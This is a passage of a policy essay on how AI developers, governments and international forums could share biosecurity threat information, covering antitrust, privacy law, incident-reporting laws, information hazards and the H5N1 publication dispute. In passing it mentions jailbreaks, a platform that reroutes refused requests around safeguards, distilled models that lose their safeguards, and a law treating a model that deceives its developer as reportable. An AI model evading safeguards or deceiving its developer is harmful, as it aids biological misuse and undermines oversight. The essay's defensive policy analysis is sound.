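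In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate releases need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, and that the most common answer was that agency guidance would help. The Chamber published no counts, so the survey is only a rough guide to opinion. But if these experts saw no need for an exemption even for a coordinated slowdown, they would be unlikely to want one for a warning about someone trying to poison people.

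Guidance would be enough for biological warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the two agencies are already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The Forum could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a specific plan. That would settle most of the doubt without an act of Congress.

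### Sharing about copied models

Critics also suspect that companies will use a safety channel to protect their profits, and the developers' response to distillation gives them some grounds. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese companies doing this. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September US developers were also warning the authorities.

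The commercial motive for preventing distillation is clear. A sponsor of a bill on distillation attacks told CyberScoop that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for US companies (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that the big laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their lead. However, distillation is also a safety problem, because a copied model may keep some of the original's knowledge of biology without its safeguards.

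The Forum's agreement also suits the problem of mass copying through false accounts better than it suits biology, because such copying is plainly unauthorised access. Companies can legitimately use one channel for both purposes, but they will tend to use it most where they stand to lose money. A count of the Forum's exchanges by subject would show whether they do.

### What a company may disclose about a user

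Privacy law is a more practical obstacle than antitrust law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. An exception lets them disclose contents to a government, but not to a rival, when they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. A company may usually give account details, such as names and payment records, to another company, but not to the government without a legal order or an emergency.

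Whether the 1986 law covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does, a developer could warn a competitor about an account but would usually have to leave out the conversation that made the account suspicious. The competitor would receive an accusation without the evidence for it, which would be especially bad for an innocent scientist. Developers could use their terms of service to ask users to consent to sharing these conversations, but few people read those terms.

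A company that suspects a slow-moving weapons project cannot cite an emergency. It would probably do better to describe the case to officials without naming anyone and let them seek a court order if they want more information.

Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their exchanges. A classifier can still block a request, but the developer may have nothing to show an investigator except that a block occurred. Developers could limit such contracts to customers whose identity and work they have checked, or add an exception that lets them keep records of blocked biological requests.

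Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that a developer might not alert the authorities for fear of leaking trade secrets or inviting regulatory liability. The 2015 Act partly addresses these concerns for cyber indicators, but no federal law does the same for warnings about biological threats.

### What the law requires companies to report

When sharing is voluntary, the company decides whether to share, but California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that limits that discretion.

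| Law | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; a model that deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
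| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's, after amendment | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary |

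The state laws may not last in their present form. The Justice Department has a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the administration has asked Congress to override some of them, according to the Wilson Center.

Suppose a user asks a company's AI model how to make a known virus spread more easily. A classifier blocks the request, and the company closes the account. Nobody is hurt, and the company never learns who the user was.

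In California, the company does not have to report the blocked request. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists expert help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. But developers must report such a risk only once it has caused harm. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical incidents. New York's law would not require a report either, and neither do the EU rules, since a blocked request injures no one.

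Even if the classifier failed and the model answered, the company would usually still have no incident to report under any of the three until somebody was hurt. If the user then released the virus and a person died, the EU duty would apply once the company learned of its model's role, while California's would probably apply only after a much larger disaster.

None of the three laws, therefore, requires the company to report the blocked request, so sharing it is voluntary. The company can tell other Forum members, though the agreement may not cover a user who didn't evade any safeguards. It can tell the police if it believes there is an emergency. The 2015 Act would protect the company only if the user had also tried something like a jailbreak.

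The laws give regulators more information about models' capabilities. Companies that have signed the safety part of the EU code send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including its potential to help with biological weapons. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize for the state the risks from using models inside the company. Regulators can learn what a model could do before anyone is harmed, but the law does not require companies to tell them who has been trying to misuse it.

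### Whether the law should demand earlier warnings

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum warned against broad reporting rules, such as requiring companies to report every serious attempt. It argued that too many reports would bury the important ones, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. For example, one company's tip might lead another to discover an incident in its own records, which it would then have 15 days to report. The Forum would leave near misses and early signs to voluntary channels.

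Its members are the companies that such rules would bind, so they benefit if the rules are narrow. The point about volume is still sound, because if developers reported every blocked biology question to California officials, most of the reports would be about students and vaccine researchers.

Raj Panjabi thinks voluntary arrangements leave too much to the companies. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. Agreeing on the trigger in advance kept officials from overreacting, and it would also have kept them from dismissing a real outbreak.

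For AI he proposes watching for three things:

- evidence that someone without advanced expertise used a model to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert
- an order for a dangerous DNA sequence that AI designed, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory
- proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires

He pairs each trigger with an action, such as independent testing before release or wider screening of DNA orders. He also says that none of his triggers is "AI answered a dangerous biological question".

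Panjabi and the Forum therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want precise thresholds, and neither would send the blocked request to a regulator on its own. They differ over who should act before harm occurs. Panjabi does not trust voluntary disclosure to reveal the danger and wants independent evaluators to test models before release.

His second trigger also reveals a gap that neither approach closes alone. A DNA supplier would see the order and a developer would see the conversation that led to it, but no law requires either to tell the other. A narrow duty could cover that case by requiring a developer to report a user to a named agency when the user had both made a serious request for help with a weapon and shown some sign of physical work, such as trying to buy materials. Few students would meet that test, and the agency could compare the report with what suppliers had seen.

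## Whether sharing spreads dangerous knowledge, and who should be told

An agency that matched a developer's report with a supplier's DNA order might stop someone from building a weapon. But it would also hold a file on what the person asked, what the model answered and which DNA the person tried to buy. A thief could learn more from that file than from either company's records. Warnings between developers pose a similar but smaller risk.

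In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined information hazards to cover the spread of any true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He lists many types, and three kinds of harm matter most for biosecurity threat information.

Sharing threat information can teach recipients a dangerous method. If a model gives a user working instructions and the developer forwards the conversation, every recipient gets the instructions too.

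Sharing can also point attackers to a promising idea without explaining how to carry it out. An attacker has many options and must work out which are worth pursuing. A list of the subjects that a company's biologists had chosen to block would shorten that search, even if every item was already in a textbook. Al-Qaeda seems to have taken such a hint from American concern about bioterrorism, which prompted it to start its own programme, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) recounts that the group then worked from published research and set up a rudimentary laboratory, but never carried out its planned attack.

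Finally, sharing can reveal gaps in safeguards. A report that a classifier fails to block a certain kind of question helps defenders fix the gap, but attackers could also use it to choose their questions. This harm usually ends when the developer closes the gap, whereas a dangerous method can't be taken back once it has spread.

The damage a leak does depends on who reads it. Lewis and colleagues point out that a sophisticated programme can rediscover the easy steps by itself, so defenders lose little by discussing them. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easy step can be risky, because many of them would never have got past it alone.

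Secrecy can do harm too. In 2013 researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it. Withholding the sequence also kept most other scientists from working on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received the bacterium and found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. A developer that believed its model had a dangerous new ability could make the same mistake if it let nobody else check.

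### The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012

Biologists have already argued about whether to share a dangerous finding with everyone, with nobody or only with selected people. In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

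The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members have security clearances, to review the papers. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals remove key details and make them available only to researchers who needed them, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The board had no legal power to enforce this. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

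That plan never came. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". American policy added to the difficulty because since 1985 it had offered only open publication or classification, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts it, and classifying work that scientists had done in the open was impractical.

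In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. The board met again in March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that withholding them would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help an attacker, and that its health benefits were doubtful because viruses in nature might evolve differently. The two sides also disagreed about whether Fouchier's altered virus was still highly dangerous to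 ferrets. The members were cleared experts who had the full data and had questioned the scientists, so a company's safety team would probably find such judgements at least as hard.

Both sides agreed on a "critical need" for a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate use for them. The first recommendation had failed largely because no such system existed. AI developers are better placed because the Frontier Model Forum agreement already gives its members a closed channel. They also have less reason to publish, since a conversation in which someone seeks help with a weapon has little value to anyone outside security work, while the bird flu papers contained science that health officials around the world might use.

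### The chance of a leak

A closed channel becomes less secure as it adds recipients. Suppose that each recipient of a warning independently has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that all *n* recipients keep the secret is 0.99^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 6% for 6 recipients and 39% for 50.

These numbers are invented, and real leaks are not independent. One break-in at a shared database could expose every recipient's copy. Recipients also differ, since a company may circulate a warning among dozens of staff while an official locks it in a safe. Leaks can also happen without malice. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warned that "just one well-meaning scientist" is enough to release a dangerous technique permanently.

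The formula also leaves out the benefit of warning each recipient. Adding a seventh recipient raises the chance of a leak by a little under one percentage point. The warning could be well worth that risk if the seventh recipient runs the model a banned user has just moved to. A recipient whose models are no use for biology can do almost nothing with the warning and shouldn't get it.

What is shared matters at least as much as the number of recipients. A 39% chance of leaking a list of closed accounts might be tolerable, but even a 6% chance of leaking a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous would probably be far too high.

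### Leaving the biology out

Supporters of sharing reply that much of the useful information contains no biology. A developer can describe how a group of accounts pays, connects and reappears after a ban, or report when a safeguard failed and on what broad class of request. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the most useful fact for another developer would have been that a platform was rerouting refused requests, and the developer could have acted on it without any information about the virus.

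This reply is mostly right, but a recipient can't tell from a description with the biology removed whether a dual-use request was dangerous or routine. An engineer may also need an example to reproduce a failure. Developers could first send a general warning, then give the details to a named biologist at a company that shows it needs them.

RAND's framework is one way to decide what belongs in each step. Reviewers score how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, each on a five-point scale. Depending on the scores, they can release the work, withhold sensitive methods or data, or in rare cases stop the project. RAND designed this for its own research, and it relies heavily on people policing themselves. A developer could use similar scores for a misuse report, preferably with a reviewer from outside the company.

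### What each circle could safely receive

The more people a circle includes, the less dangerous the information it receives should be.

| Recipients | Could safely receive | Should usually not receive |
|---|---|---|
| A closed group of developers | Account patterns, jailbreaks without the biology, warnings of failed safeguards | Laboratory methods, or a scientist's name when the research subject is the only ground for suspicion |
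| Cleared staff in government and industry | Dangerous prompts and answers, test results, classified intelligence | Product secrets, or users' identities without a legal basis |
| An international forum | Published test methods, common definitions, general descriptions of risk | Working jailbreaks, unfixed weaknesses, details of live cases |
| The public | Numbers of cases, broad categories, lessons from failures after a fix | Anything that would help someone repeat the misuse |

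The public should usually be told last, but it should still be told something. Anthropic withheld names and technical details from its September report, and outside experts could still argue about what the cases meant. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious. It warns on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that publications on AI and biological threats can create "significant information and attention hazards", and it publishes such material only after experts have reviewed it. That caution makes sense for test questions and threat models.

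### Classified intelligence and the AI Threat Fusion Center

Governments also hold intelligence that could help developers design classifiers, such as which techniques a weapons programme would pursue. Scientists have lacked such information before. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Holtcamp notes that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information on the spread of smallpox, so they could not fully judge the risk of publishing.

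The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for developers and the government to share information with each other, and compares this to cybersecurity. The Commission argues that developers need threat information from the government "to build meaningful safeguards", and that agencies need access to advanced models to understand what they can do. The need is real, but the Commission doesn't say who should send what to whom.

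In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and industry staff with security clearances would work together, starting with biology. Companies would send it suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about their models' capabilities, and evidence of foreign misuse. They would withhold proprietary information and logs that identify users.

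The center's analysts would compare this material with secret intelligence and then write "tear line" versions of their conclusions, which leave out the most sensitive parts so that people with lower clearance can read them. A developer might learn that it should block a certain type of request without learning how the government reached that conclusion. Only a small group could see more, because clearances are slow to obtain and open only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many foreigners. For especially sensitive matters, the center could give a particular person a one-time briefing.

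Such a body could also solve a legal problem. Export-control law restricts who may receive information that could help spread weapons. A company that sends a dangerous finding to the wrong person risks civil or criminal penalties, so its safest course is to tell nobody. Hersman argues that a center with a clear mandate could settle who may receive such findings, although Congress might still have to change the law. Companies would also send anonymised data to the center instead of to each other, which would reduce the antitrust risk.

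Hersman published the proposal two weeks after the government let Anthropic restore the models it had withdrawn in June, and she acknowledges that trust was low. Her plan would bar officials from using what companies share for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and protect companies from liability when they share in good faith. Companies and government would jointly govern the center.

Those protections would encourage companies to take part, but they would also limit what the center could do. Without users' identities or a link to law enforcement, it could recognise a weapons project but be unable to stop the person behind it, so it would need a separate, lawful way to refer serious cases to investigators. Its files would also be very valuable to spies, because they would hold dangerous answers from several companies' models alongside intelligence on real weapons programmes. Even a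 tear line reveals something, since a warning to watch for a technique suggests that the government thinks it could work. The center should therefore store as little as it can and send each company only what that company can use.

### NTI's AIxBio Global Forum

Hersman would bring in allies through a network of national bodies, because negotiating a fully joint center would take too long. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has convened a much wider group, an international forum on AI and biology that one of its reports had recommended. The forum first met online in April 2024. NTI says participants included staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States.

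The forum has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page lists those who chose to make their role public, among them people from Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, RAND and Tianjin University. The list includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, though people from those companies may be unlisted members.

The forum's founding white paper, NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, proposes that the forum build a common understanding of the risks, guide research and spread good practice. It recommends an independent organisation for now rather than a United Nations agency, because the UN's aviation body takes more than two years to develop a standard. It warns that details of a developer's guardrails could be both a trade secret and an information hazard, and leaves the forum to decide how to handle them at its early meetings.

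More than 35 experts signed the forum's 2025 statement, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* asks governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards and governance together, but does not propose exchanging threat information. Nor do the three actions NTI recommended alongside it, which concern funding for safeguards, incentives for responsible research and wider adoption of good practice.

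One of the forum's technical projects could begin to close the gap between developers and DNA suppliers. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported in autumn 2024 that a working group had discussed standards for recording how people use biological design tools. A DNA supplier could consult these records when judging a customer's intentions.

### Sharing test methods with China

In 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, started a working group for people from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test AI models' biological capabilities. A government network that includes UK AISI also works on testing methods, but China is not one of its ten members.

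The group wants to make test results comparable. Two evaluators can test the same model and get different scores because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and readers may wrongly conclude that the model changed. The members plan a common reporting template to prevent this, and shared terms for what a test can prove. If a model refuses a dangerous question, for example, its safeguards worked under those conditions, but the model may still be capable of answering. A government that received a foreign warning about a model would need to know whether the evaluator had tested the model's safeguards or its capability.

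NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) allows participants to discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, jailbreaks, biological protocols or weaknesses of particular models. They may repeat what others say in meetings but may not reveal who said it.

These rules let rivals share methods for testing models and reporting results. They exclude live threat information, such as who is attempting misuse and which safeguards are failing. Unlike a live warning, a good test method stays useful for months or years, and sharing it doesn't involve accusing anyone.

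The drawback is that the group can't examine the most worrying results, which companies are least likely to publish. If a Chinese laboratory privately found that its model could help a novice make a weapon, an American evaluator in the group could not check the finding. The botulinum case suggests that checking can matter a great deal. The two governments could allow such a check through a separate agreement, perhaps by letting each side run its own test and share only the conclusion.

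Rival states have less room to share information about users. If Anthropic had sent its chikungunya findings to the government behind the military institute, it might have shown a weapons programme how to avoid detection next time. Rivals could still share information about terrorists, because an epidemic would threaten both countries. One government could warn the other that someone on its territory was seeking a pathogen without revealing which model the person had used or how the developer had noticed. A company should not send that warning itself, because it would have little idea whether a foreign government meant to stop an attack or to punish a scientist it already disliked.
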